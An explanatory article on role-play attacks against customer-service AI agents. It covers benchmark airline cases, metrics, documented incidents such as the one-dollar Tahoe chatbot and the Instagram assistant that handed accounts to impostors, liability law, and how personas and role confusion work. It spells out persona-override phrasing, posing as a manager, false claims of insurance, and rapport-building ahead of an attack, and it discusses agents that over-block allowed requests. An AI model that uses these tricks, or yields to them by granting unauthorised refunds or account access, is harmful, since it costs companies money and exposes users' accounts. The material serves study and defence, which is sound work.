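# Role-play attacks on customer-service AI models, and how far prompt fixes and filter models stop them

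## How a customer-service model works and what counts as an attack on it

A customer-service agent is a large language model that a company deploys to talk with its customers. Some agents only answer questions. Others can also open and change a customer's records, so they can cancel a booking, pay out a refund or issue a voucher without staff oversight. The company limits what the agent may grant, usually in plain English, in instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. Customers can sometimes get the agent to exceed those limits through a role-play attack, in which they tell it that it is now a different assistant with different rules, claim to be a manager, or say that something happened when it did not. Defences range from rewording the agent's instructions to having a second model check each action before it takes effect.

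### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It relies on the software around it to do anything else, such as opening a database or moving money.

The company starts every conversation with a *system prompt*, which states the model's role and rules. The airline sample in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) gives the model the role of a professional customer-service agent, tells it to resolve the customer's issue efficiently and within company policy, and lists fourteen tools, from flight searches to a transfer to human staff. The *policy*, which can run to several pages, is the company's written rules on what the agent may grant, to whom and under what conditions. In the systems that researchers test, the policy is usually part of the system prompt, and Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that it appears nowhere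 else.

A *tool call* is a structured request that the model writes and company software executes. It names a function and supplies details such as a reservation number. Read-only calls look up information, while state-changing calls alter records or move money. The airline agent has six state-changing calls: book a trip, cancel a trip, change a trip's flights, change its passengers, change its baggage, and send a travel certificate (a voucher). The model and the customer can access the database only through tool calls.

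After each customer message, the model produces either a reply or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the software executes the call, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The customer sees only the replies.

### A customer wants to cancel a ticket

Most of the evidence on these agents builds on *τ-bench*, a test environment from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the company Sierra. One language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a written policy and tools to read and change an invented database, which in the airline version holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and whether the agent's replies included all the information the customer needed.

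The airline policy in *τ-bench* provides a good example. Suppose a customer bought a basic economy ticket five days ago without travel insurance, and their plans have since changed. They ask the agent to cancel the trip and refund the fare.

Under the policy, anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Business tickets can always be cancelled. Economy and basic economy tickets can otherwise be cancelled only if the customer bought travel insurance and is cancelling for a reason it covers, which means health or weather. Membership status makes no difference. This customer meets none of these conditions, so the ticket is non-refundable.

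A well-behaved agent asks for the user ID, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling. It then fetches the reservation with a read-only call, which returns the cabin class, the time of booking and the insurance status. The agent compares these with the policy, refuses, and makes no state-changing call. If the customer had been insured and ill, the agent would have listed the cancellation details, waited for an explicit yes and called the cancellation tool. The refund would have gone back to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

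If the agent calls the cancellation tool anyway, the call goes through. *τ-bench* enforces some rules in code, such as returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile or when the agent tries to exchange a retail order that has not yet arrived. But the policy includes a warning that the software does not check the cancellation rules and that the agent must do so before calling the tool. Whether this customer gets the refund therefore depends only on how the model handles a few sentences of English.

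Those sentences affect how well the model performs. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the system prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Airline fare rules are fairly arbitrary, so a model cannot guess them.

The facts in the example also differ in whether the agent can check them. The reservation record shows the booking time, cabin and insurance, so an agent that looks there can catch a lie about any of them. The agent has only the customer's word on why they are cancelling. None of the airline tools reports whether somebody is ill, so even a careful agent cannot tell a sick insured traveller from a healthy one who is pretending.

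### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and role-play

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term *prompt injection* in 2022, objects that people confuse the two. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which reserve "jailbreaking" for attempts to defeat the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on the model, and works because the developer joins trusted instructions and untrusted input into a single text.

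Other bodies define these attacks differently. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "direct prompting attacks" for any attack by a system's main user. These include jailbreaks, which are meant to get round restrictions on the model's output, and direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions are combined with higher-trust ones from the application's designer. The security foundation OWASP, which in August 2026 again ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks, uses the term for almost any user input that alters a model's intended behaviour, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026).

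Under Willison's definitions, a customer who talks an airline's AI agent into a forbidden refund is using prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, because the rule being broken is the airline's, not the model developer's. Under NIST's definitions, it can be both. The wider sense of "jailbreak", which covers rules set by instructions as well as by training, is more useful for customer service because the rules at stake are nearly always the company's.

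NIST's taxonomy lists *role-play* as one of several jailbreak techniques, in which the attacker gets the model to adopt a persona whose behaviour conflicts with its original purpose. The best-known persona is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes as an AI model with no rules. In customer service, a *role-play attack* gives either the model or the user an invented role, situation or authority that makes the forbidden act seem proper. The customer with the non-refundable ticket might recast the agent as an assistant with looser rules, pose as an airline supervisor who has already approved the refund, or lie about the facts. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this case. The attacker falsely claims to have bought insurance, or claims that the airline cancelled the flight, gives a medical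 reason, and doesn't mention the basic economy fare or the change of plans.

That lie differs from a persona because it contains no instruction, and this matters for defence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces prompt injection to the lack of any boundary inside a model between instructions and data, since the model only predicts what comes next in a run of text. This explains the persona well, because the customer's instruction competes with the company's. But a false claim of insurance is data, of exactly the kind that the policy tells the agent to act on. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still accept the claim unless it also looked up the record.

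Customers who use a loophole in a company's policy without lying are not attacking the model. The same airline policy lets basic economy passengers pay to move to a higher cabin and lets business passengers cancel at any time. Read literally, it seems to let a customer upgrade first and cancel afterwards. A customer who does that hasn't lied or broken any rule. The policy is badly drafted, and the airline should fix the problem by redrafting it.

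### Embarrassing words, promises and actions

People tend to file every chatbot mishap under the same heading, but a manipulated agent can do three quite different things.

The agent can say something embarrassing, such as insulting the airline or calling its fare rules absurd, which harms the company's reputation. It can also make a *verbal commitment*, which is a promise in text without any tool call, as when a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for one dollar. The promise doesn't change the company's records. Whether the company has to honour it is a legal question, and the company may well end up paying to avoid an argument. Finally, the agent can execute a forbidden action, such as running the cancellation tool, which changes the database and starts a refund before anyone at the airline has read the conversation.

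An agent can make harmful statements without taking harmful actions, and the reverse. An agent without tools can embarrass its owner and make promises, but it cannot pay out money. An agent with tools can issue an improper refund in a polite conversation that attracts no attention. It can also tell a customer about a refund that it never made, and the chat log is then the company's only record of that promise. A check on tool calls cannot catch the promise, and a filter for offensive language is unlikely to flag a courteous message about a refund.

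The tests mostly score what an agent does rather than what it says. *τ-bench* checks the final database and whether required information is present, so an agent that wrongly promised a refund but never issued it could still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap: an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the policy but can score full marks. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), narrows the gap by also requiring certain natural-language statements about the conversation to be true, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains. A third version, used in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), updates the airline policy. Even so, the figures on attacks mostly cover executed actions, and much less is known about how often agents can be led into making promises.

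### Who the attacker is

The attacker is an ordinary customer using a chat window, who can send messages, read the replies, change approach after a refusal, and start a new chat. They cannot edit the system prompt or the database, and they cannot see the tool calls. Nakash and colleagues assume the attacker wants a particular personal benefit, such as a refund on a ticket that does not qualify for one.

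Researchers disagree about how much the attacker knows. Nakash and colleagues give their attacker the full policy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) withholds the policy, the system prompt and the tool descriptions, so its attacker has to find the weak points by talking. Both assumptions fit real cases, sometimes within one company. An airline has to publish its fare rules but has less reason to publish its rules on goodwill payments. Under the *τ-bench* policy, for example, certain customers can have a certificate worth $100 per passenger when a flight is cancelled, but the agent may not offer it unless the customer complains and explicitly asks for compensation. A customer who has read that rule knows what to ask for and which membership tier to claim.

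Much of the research on jailbreaks concerns a different attacker, who wants the model to produce harmful material such as instructions for a weapon. NIST classifies this as "misuse enablement" and the manipulation of an agent's tools as an integrity violation. A request for weapon instructions is objectionable whoever sends it, and a filter can often recognise it from the words alone. But a request to cancel a flight is harmless in itself, and can be legitimate from one customer and forbidden from another even if the wording is identical. Kang and colleagues argue that whether an action complies with company policy generally depends on what has happened in the conversation, such as an identity check or an explicit confirmation, and has little to do with how toxic any single message is.

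Indirect prompt injection is a separate problem, in which the attacker never talks to the model but plants instructions in material it will read later. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV directing the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. A customer-service agent that reads emails or attachments faces this risk too, but defences against it can start from the principle that the model should not take instructions from a document, whereas customers are supposed to make requests.

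### Counting successes and wrong refusals

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the forbidden action. It excludes the agent's other mistakes. If an agent tries to cancel the non-refundable ticket but enters the wrong reservation number, the attacker has gained nothing. Nakash and colleagues count only attempts that end in the specific unauthorised action the attacker wanted.

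A single rate understates what a patient customer can do. Nakash and colleagues therefore run each attack four times and also estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. With *c* successes in *n* trials, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If an attack works in one of four trials, its success rate is 25%, but a customer who makes two of those four attempts, picked at random, has a 50% chance of getting the refund. Yao and colleagues measure reliability from the company's side, as the chance that the agent handles a task correctly in all of *k* trials.

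The agent sometimes takes a forbidden action when a customer simply asks, because it misapplies a rule or skips a check. An attack success rate is therefore most informative when compared with how often plain requests on the same tasks lead to forbidden actions.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues report a broader figure, the *attack-induced failure rate*. It counts a conversation as a failure if the agent uses a forbidden tool or if the database ends up in the wrong state. After running out of tactics, many of their attackers ask for something the policy allows. If the agent has become suspicious and refuses this too, the conversation counts as a failure, even though the attacker gained nothing. The two rates are not interchangeable, and the broader one will usually be higher for the same conversations.

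That suspicious agent is *over-blocking*, which means refusing or stopping a request that the policy allows. In the airline example, an insured customer who really is ill would be unable to cancel the trip. Any attack success rate has to be reported alongside over-blocking, because an agent that refuses everyone gets a perfect score against attackers. Kang and colleagues count 24 tasks where the agent should refuse and 26 where it should act among the 50 airline tasks in the second version of the benchmark. A program that refused every request could therefore pass up to 48% of them. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 handled 46% of the tasks correctly in all four trials.

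## What people have got live customer-service models to agree to

Most public evidence about attacks on live customer-service models comes from screenshots that customers posted and what the companies then told reporters. In nearly all cases, the model said something embarrassing or promised something, and the company lost little or nothing. The exception is a 2026 attack on Instagram's support assistant, which carried out the harmful action itself and let strangers take over thousands of accounts.

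### The one-dollar Tahoe

In December 2023 the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a chatbot built by the software company Fullpath and advertised as running on ChatGPT. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using its chatbots, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

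Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars, wanted to know how general the chatbot was, so he asked it to write a Python script, and it did. His screenshots went viral, and other people came to the site to see what else they could get the chatbot to do.

One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot that its new objective was to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe every answer as legally binding. He then said that he needed a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and had a budget of one dollar. The chatbot accepted and called the deal binding, using the phrase he had supplied, according to GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023).

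Colin Fraser, a data scientist, posed as a manager at the dealership, told the chatbot that it could negotiate prices, and then played the customer as well. When the "customer" made a low offer, the chatbot asked the "manager" whether to accept it. According to DailyAI's *Chevy dealer's chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023), Fraser got the chatbot to lower the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and include custom extras, a dinner and a weekend at a resort.

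Fraser's deal is more worrying than the famous Tahoe deal. A price cut of about 7% looks like an ordinary sale, but any employee who saw a one-dollar SUV in the chat log would know that something had gone wrong.

The dealership adjusted the chatbot and believed it had fixed the problem. DailyAI reports that a user soon got round the change by first setting a rule that a certain famous executive could have any car for free, and then claiming to be him. After that, Fullpath took the chatbot off that dealer's site. Nobody has published the text of the fix, so it is unclear whether it was a careful rewrite of the system prompt or a hurried addition.

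The dealership honoured none of the offers. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, told GM Authority that dealers had adopted the tool independently and that questions about it should go to the dealers.

Many other attempts failed. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath counted more than 3,000 over the weekend and claimed to have thwarted every one. That can't be true if an "attempt" includes trying to get a silly promise, because the screenshots show several that worked. It may be true of attempts to extract the dealership's data, which the statement also mentions. Some independent evidence supports the broader claim that many attempts failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often turned down silly requests, and when The Autopian's reporter tried to buy an electric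 Blazer for a dollar from another dealer's Fullpath chatbot, it refused.

### A rude parcel bot and an 80% discount

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a classical musician in London, got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to insult DPD after it failed to help him find a parcel. According to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*, he asked it for a joke, then experimented further and found that it would swear and criticise DPD when he told it to. It also wrote a poem about how bad the company was.

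DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before and immediately disabled the AI part of the service, according to Fortune (2024). The incident embarrassed the company but caused no reported financial loss. DPD's explanation is plausible, since it had used AI in the chatbot for years without a similar scandal, but it did not say what the update had changed.

Companies still have trouble keeping these models on topic. In March 2026 a user got the restaurant chain Chipotle's agent to answer coding questions, much as White had done with the Chevrolet chatbot more than two years earlier. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) calls this a minor embarrassment, and points out that the company also risked paying for a lot of computing unrelated to its business. Chipotle fixed the problem. Users of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, were doing the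 same thing that month, and Amazon had not stopped them.

The promise with the most money at stake came from a small British business's chatbot. The case rests entirely on the account of the owner, who asked for help on a Reddit legal advice forum in February 2026. The chatbot answered questions between 6pm and 9am, when the owner was away, and had worked well for more than six months before a customer spent an hour chatting with it.

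dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* quotes the owner on what happened. The customer got the chatbot to show how good it was at percentages, moved on to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and acted impressed. The chatbot produced a discount code for 25% off and later raised the offer to 80%. At no point, in this telling, did the customer claim to be a manager or give the chatbot a new persona. He only kept the conversation hypothetical until the chatbot wrote something that he could present as real. Anthropic's own staff also talked a model into discounts in Project Vend, the company's trial of a shop run by a model.

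The chatbot had made the code up, so the shop's checkout rejected it. According to Hinojosa in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the customer paid a deposit anyway on an order of more than £8,000 and put the code in the comments box. When the owner wrote to cancel, the customer threatened to sue. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

If £8,000 was the full price of the goods, the discount would have cost the shop £6,400. The shop avoided that loss because the chatbot could only write a code in the chat, not create one in the shop's system. With a working tool for issuing discounts, the same conversation might have ended in a valid order at a fifth of the price.

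### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

Meta, which owns Instagram, gave its support assistant that kind of power. Meta rolled out the assistant in March 2026 to help people who had lost access to their accounts, and it could trigger a password-reset email.

Attackers posed as account owners and asked the assistant to use a new email address for the accounts. It complied, which let them set new passwords. This is the simplest kind of role-play attack, in which the user claims an identity and asks for something its real holder could have. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions for the trick spread on Telegram at the end of May. The Obama White House's old account and that of a senior member of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. The hackers also boasted of taking short, desirable account names that could supposedly be resold for more than half a million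 dollars.

The attacks began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them more than six weeks later, on 31 May, according to its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The entry puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some of them may have reset their own passwords legitimately. The total of 20,225 may be too high for the same reason.

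In the letter, Meta maintains that the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code, saying the system did not check whether the address the user gave matched the one on the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, described the problem to Krebs on Security as one of persuasion, comparing support bots with human staff whom attackers talk into granting access.

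Both accounts can be right, but the evidence favours Meta's account of what failed. The attackers do not seem to have needed prolonged flattery or an elaborate story. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports that they simply asked and the assistant complied. Meta has not published the assistant's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was instructed to refuse unfamiliar addresses. If it wasn't, it broke no rule. The case therefore reveals little about how well a model resists persuasion, but it does show how much damage a compliant model can do when the software behind it accepts whatever it passes on.

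Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were safe from the hackers' method, as even the hackers acknowledged.

Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the assistant and cancelled all outstanding reset links on the day it identified the attacks. It promised to fix the missing check before bringing the tool back. But two days after the discovery, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on the same Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Some of those users may have only just noticed an earlier theft, so the reports do not prove that Meta's fix failed.

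### Costly answers without an attacker

A company can end up paying for what its chatbot writes even when the customer is honest. In the best-known example, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares (discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family) after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot replied that he could travel first and apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to in the same message, ruled out applications after travel.

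Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied well within the 90 days, without success. An employee conceded in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In February 2024 British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

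The evidence in the Air Canada case doesn't show that a language model invented the policy, though people often cite the case as an example of this. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Somebody at the airline may have written the wrong answer.

BMW Toronto's chatbot, "Quinn", is a clearer case. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership because the car needed expensive repairs. In June 2026 CBC News reported that he had exchanged text messages with Quinn, and The Drive adds that he did not know it was a chatbot. Quinn offered him C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on the car. For fun, Giacomelli asked for C$28,000. According to The Autopian's summary of the CBC report, Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable and suggested he come in that afternoon.

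Shortly afterwards, a human sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer. The chatbot had confused the amount needed to pay off the loan with the price the dealership was willing to pay. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that reinstating the original offer cost the dealership about C$7,000, and that it did so only after CBC, the national broadcaster, contacted it. Guessing Headlights' *BMW Dealership's AI Chatbot Offered a Customer $27,000 for His Car* suggests that the Air Canada ruling made paying the sensible choice, though the press attention may also have influenced the dealership.

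A smaller mistake followed in July at the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap. A typo in an email to a customer made it look as though a subscription would shrink from 48 rolls to 24 while the price went up. When the customer wrote back to check, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong figure and apologised for the unclear message, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company shut the agent down once someone pointed out the error.

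A filter that looks for manipulative customers would not have stopped any of these conversations, because Moffatt and the toilet-paper customer asked sensible questions and Giacomelli haggled over a car.

### Who has to honour a chatbot's promise

The tribunal in the Air Canada case decided a fairly narrow question, but its ruling is still the one people usually cite. More than two years later, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) begins its account of companies' liability with that ruling.

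Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. He had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that he had reasonably relied on that statement, and that he had lost money as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found for him on every point. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

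Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In his view, a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on it.

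Meghan Higgins, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects that when something goes wrong with a consumer chatbot, courts will look to the business that deployed it. But she notes in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks* that the judgment's effect is confined to that case. The judgment also left open whether a company can protect itself through its contract terms, because Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

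The ruling also did not establish that a chatbot's promise is a contract. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, whereas a contract entitles them to what the company promised. Moffatt would have received about the same amount either way, because Rivers awarded him the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fare. Bakke, however, spent nothing in reliance on the chatbot's answer, so he had no loss to recover, and he could get a Tahoe for a dollar only if the dealership had agreed to sell him one.

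A customer who wants the company to keep the chatbot's promise might rely on *apparent authority*. Under this doctrine, a business can be bound by someone who acted for it without permission, if the business led a reasonable customer to think they had permission. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine to chatbots because the company chooses to deploy the chatbot, brands it and decides how to supervise it, while the customer cannot know which promises the company has authorised. Hinojosa would not let companies use a standard disclaimer to avoid being bound, since that would undermine the trust that an official support channel invites.

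She answers the objection that liability will discourage companies from trying new technology by arguing that it will encourage them to build more accurate chatbots and keep people involved. Her argument about who can best prevent the harm is strong, but Rivers did not need the doctrine, having treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own.

Both routes depend on what the customer could reasonably believe, so a manipulator is in a much weaker position than Moffatt or Giacomelli. Bakke had told the chatbot to call its offer binding, and Fraser had posed as the manager who approved his discount, so neither could plausibly claim that the dealership had misled him. Business Insider described the Tahoe deal as not legally binding, which is very probably correct, although no court has ruled on it.

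The British customer is a harder case. According to the owner, he steered and flattered the chatbot, but it is not clear that he told it anything false, and shoppers are allowed to ask for a discount. The strongest point against him is that he placed the order after the checkout rejected the code, when he had good reason to suspect that the shop had never approved it. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's behaviour made this dispute easier to resolve.

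A company that wants to use this defence needs a record of the whole conversation. Moffatt proved his case partly with a screenshot of one reply. A manipulator's screenshot would look just as convincing if it left out the messages he used to set up the answer.

Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect disputes to be more complicated when a supplier provides the chatbot, as Fullpath did, though a company that has to compensate a customer will sometimes be able to recover the money from the supplier.

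### Why the cases give no success rate

The Chevrolet weekend is the only one of these attacks for which anyone has published a number of attempts. At least six successes became public: the Python script, the Tahoe, the discounted Trax, the bypass of the fix, a Tesla recommendation reported by DailyAI, and a chat mentioned by The Autopian in which the chatbot appeared to recommend a Ford pickup. Six successes in Fullpath's 3,000 attempts would be a rate of roughly one in 500, but that counts only the successes that became public.

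That figure is close to meaningless. Fullpath did not explain what it counted as an attempt, and it did not regard any of the attempts as successful. Some people may have succeeded without posting about it. Most of the visitors were there for fun, and Horwitz told Business Insider that they kept trying for hours. Even with a low success rate per attempt, a persistent person could have a high chance of eventually succeeding.

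The cases that reach the news are also unrepresentative. People post about a one-dollar SUV, but a customer who has talked an agent into a $50 credit has good reason to keep it to himself, and the company may never find out or may prefer not to mention it. Meta's figures are public because the company had to report a possible exposure of personal data. Undeserved refunds don't expose anyone's data, so a company that paid out thousands of them could keep that private.

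The published cases could also make the danger look greater than it is. Fullpath described its chatbot as a limited version of GPT-4, which is now outdated, and newer models may be much harder to fool with the same tricks. To find out, somebody has to make a known number of attempts against a known policy and check what the agent did each time. None of these companies has published such results.

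## How role-play moves a model away from its instructions

The customers who talked chatbots into agreeing to a one-dollar Tahoe and an 80% discount used ordinary sentences. This worked because the model receives both the company's rules and the customer's messages as text, and it has only that text to determine which to follow when they conflict.

### One sequence of tokens

Software cuts all the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into a single sequence. The system prompt comes first, followed by the customer's first message, the model's reply, any tool calls with their results, and so on up to the latest message. Special markers show where each part starts and where it came from. Developers train models to give these parts different authority, so that the system prompt outranks the customer's messages and a tool result counts as information rather than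 an instruction.

Models follow the markers less closely than this design assumes. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source it attributed each token to. The training passages were identical except for their markers, so the classifiers could learn only how the markers affect that activity. The researchers then labelled user text from 200 real conversations as tool output. In all four models tested, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the model was treating the text as user text.

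The later a passage came in the sequence, the less it also registered internally as system text, and adding system markers did not change this. Ye and colleagues offer this as the reason long system prompts lose some of their effect. A company whose policy runs to several pages may well have this problem, since most of its rules come far from the start.

Some of this evidence comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues reworded hostile messages that imitated a more trusted source. Removing the imitation while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The classifier scores are only correlated with success. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, 2% succeeded where the model's internal representation of the planted command least resembled user text, compared with 70% where it most resembled it.

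A customer might exploit this confusion by writing in the style of an internal company notice. A false claim of illness can work even if the model isn't confused in this way.

### A persona made of text

The airline's "professional customer-service agent" is a role created by the system prompt. The model plays it on top of another character, which comes from training. During *pre-training*, a model learns to predict text by all kinds of writers and characters. Developers then train it further to answer as one of them, a helpful AI assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author and the assistant to a character the author writes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete this account is, but it fits customer service well, because the company adds a second role to the assistant with a few sentences of its own.

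The second role seems to alter the first without replacing it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into separate features. Assigned personas kept a core of features associated with the default assistant, while characters in stories the model wrote lacked it. Amplifying some of those features brought the assistant back even after the model had started speaking as the persona.

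*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested how much an assigned persona depends on the text describing it. The agent showed no failures in 20 trials when the description stayed in the input on every turn. Without the description, agents often still behaved normally, but in one follow-up, all ten agents that seemed healthy named Claude, the underlying assistant, when asked directly about their identity. In another, putting the description back restored the persona in all ten sessions. The samples are small, but the persona changed when the researchers changed the text.

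A customer cannot delete the system prompt. They can only add text that points to a different role or situation, and this works because of how the model writes a reply. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the sequence. If $x$ is everything in the sequence so far and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

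$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Both the policy and everything the customer has typed are part of $x$. A rule against refunds lowers the probability of a refund, but a convincing story can raise it again. Nothing in the formula sets the probability of a forbidden reply to zero. The same is true of tool calls, which the model writes token by token like any other text, so only software outside the model can rule a call out completely.

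Each token in a reply depends on the ones before it, so the first few words strongly influence the rest. A reply that opens by agreeing to a refund is likely to go on agreeing.

### Four ways to reframe a request

The most obvious attack gives the model a new role or objective. A customer might say that the airline's assistant has been replaced by a more generous one whose job is to approve whatever travellers want. An attack of this kind worked on the Chevrolet chatbot, and the DAN persona works the same way. These attacks openly contradict the system prompt, so developers can collect examples and train models against them. In tests by Nakash and colleagues, DAN was less effective than simply asking for the forbidden action.

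A hypothetical question that gradually turns into a real transaction is harder to spot. The customer asks what a passenger on a flexible fare would get back, has the agent calculate the refund for their own booking as an example, and then writes as though both had agreed to it. The British shop's chatbot offered 80% off after a similar exchange. The customer never asks for much in any one message. By the end, the conversation contains several replies in which the model treats the refund as normal, and these make its next reply more likely to do the same.

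Other customers invent a role for themselves rather than for the model. Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated customers claim authority, cite approval from an earlier agent, or argue that a relative should count as the account holder. Some claims like these would justify the request if they were true, since the real owner of an Instagram account is entitled to reset its password. But if the policy gives supervisors no power to waive fare rules in a chat, the agent can refuse a customer who claims to be a supervisor without checking whether the claim is true.

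A customer can also keep both roles as they are and lie about the facts, for instance by claiming to have bought insurance. An agent that looks up the reservation will find no insurance, but some of the attackers in TACT-Bench then claim that the record is out of date. The agent must choose between the record and the customer's explanation. Telling it to check the record isn't enough unless the policy also requires the agent to trust the record over the customer.

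### Persistence, silence and an honest first request

Nakash and colleagues found that an agent that had rejected a false premise would often accept it when the attacker worked it back into the conversation later. But a firm refusal, or recognition that the customer meant harm, typically blocked the attack. Persistence therefore seems to work best on an agent that has hesitated without clearly refusing.

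A long role-play can move a model away from its instructions partly by chance, because each new message is another opportunity for an unlikely reply. The company's system prompt may also lose influence as the conversation grows. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from a persona set by the system prompt within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declined.

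Nakash and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out disqualifying facts, such as the fare type, adds little to an attack, although they call it important. They built their automated attacker from several components and removed them in turn. Without the component that advises what to leave out, the success rate dropped from 70% to 67.5%, a difference of two conversations in 80. Without the one that plans the deception, it fell to about 47%, not far above the rate for simply asking. The attacker may have left out disqualifying facts even without the advice. But the reservation record shows the fare type whether or not the customer mentions it, so leaving it out can help only if the agent doesn't check the record or ignores it.

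Rapport has a larger effect. In tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, simulated customers first completed an honest task, such as naming a registered person to collect an order, and then attempted an unrelated attack in the same conversation. The honest task gave them no authority for the second request, but the attack-induced failure rate still rose for all six models, by an average of 17 percentage points.

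When the attack followed an honest task, two of the models failed 57.2% of the time, compared with 39.9% for attacks of similar length without one. The extra length of the conversation therefore does not explain the effect of the honest task. The models had not simply lost track of the policy either, since two models failed 51.3% of the time when the researchers sent the full policy again just before the attack and 50.4% of the time without the reminder.

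Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the honest task builds trust. The model may instead be continuing a pattern, since the sequence now contains a clear example of this customer asking for something and the agent doing it. The experiment cannot tell these explanations apart. Starting with a friendly chat that involves no tool call, or with an honest request that the agent has to refuse, would help.

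Opening with an honest task also appears to work better than the *foot-in-the-door* technique, in which each small commitment leads towards the forbidden request. The failure rate was 31 points higher on average when attackers began with an honest task. But those attackers then also used TACT-Bench's own stories and tactics, so the gap does not measure the effect of the opening alone.

### Training that pulls in two directions

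The early paper *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long since outdated, and proposed two causes for why models give in.

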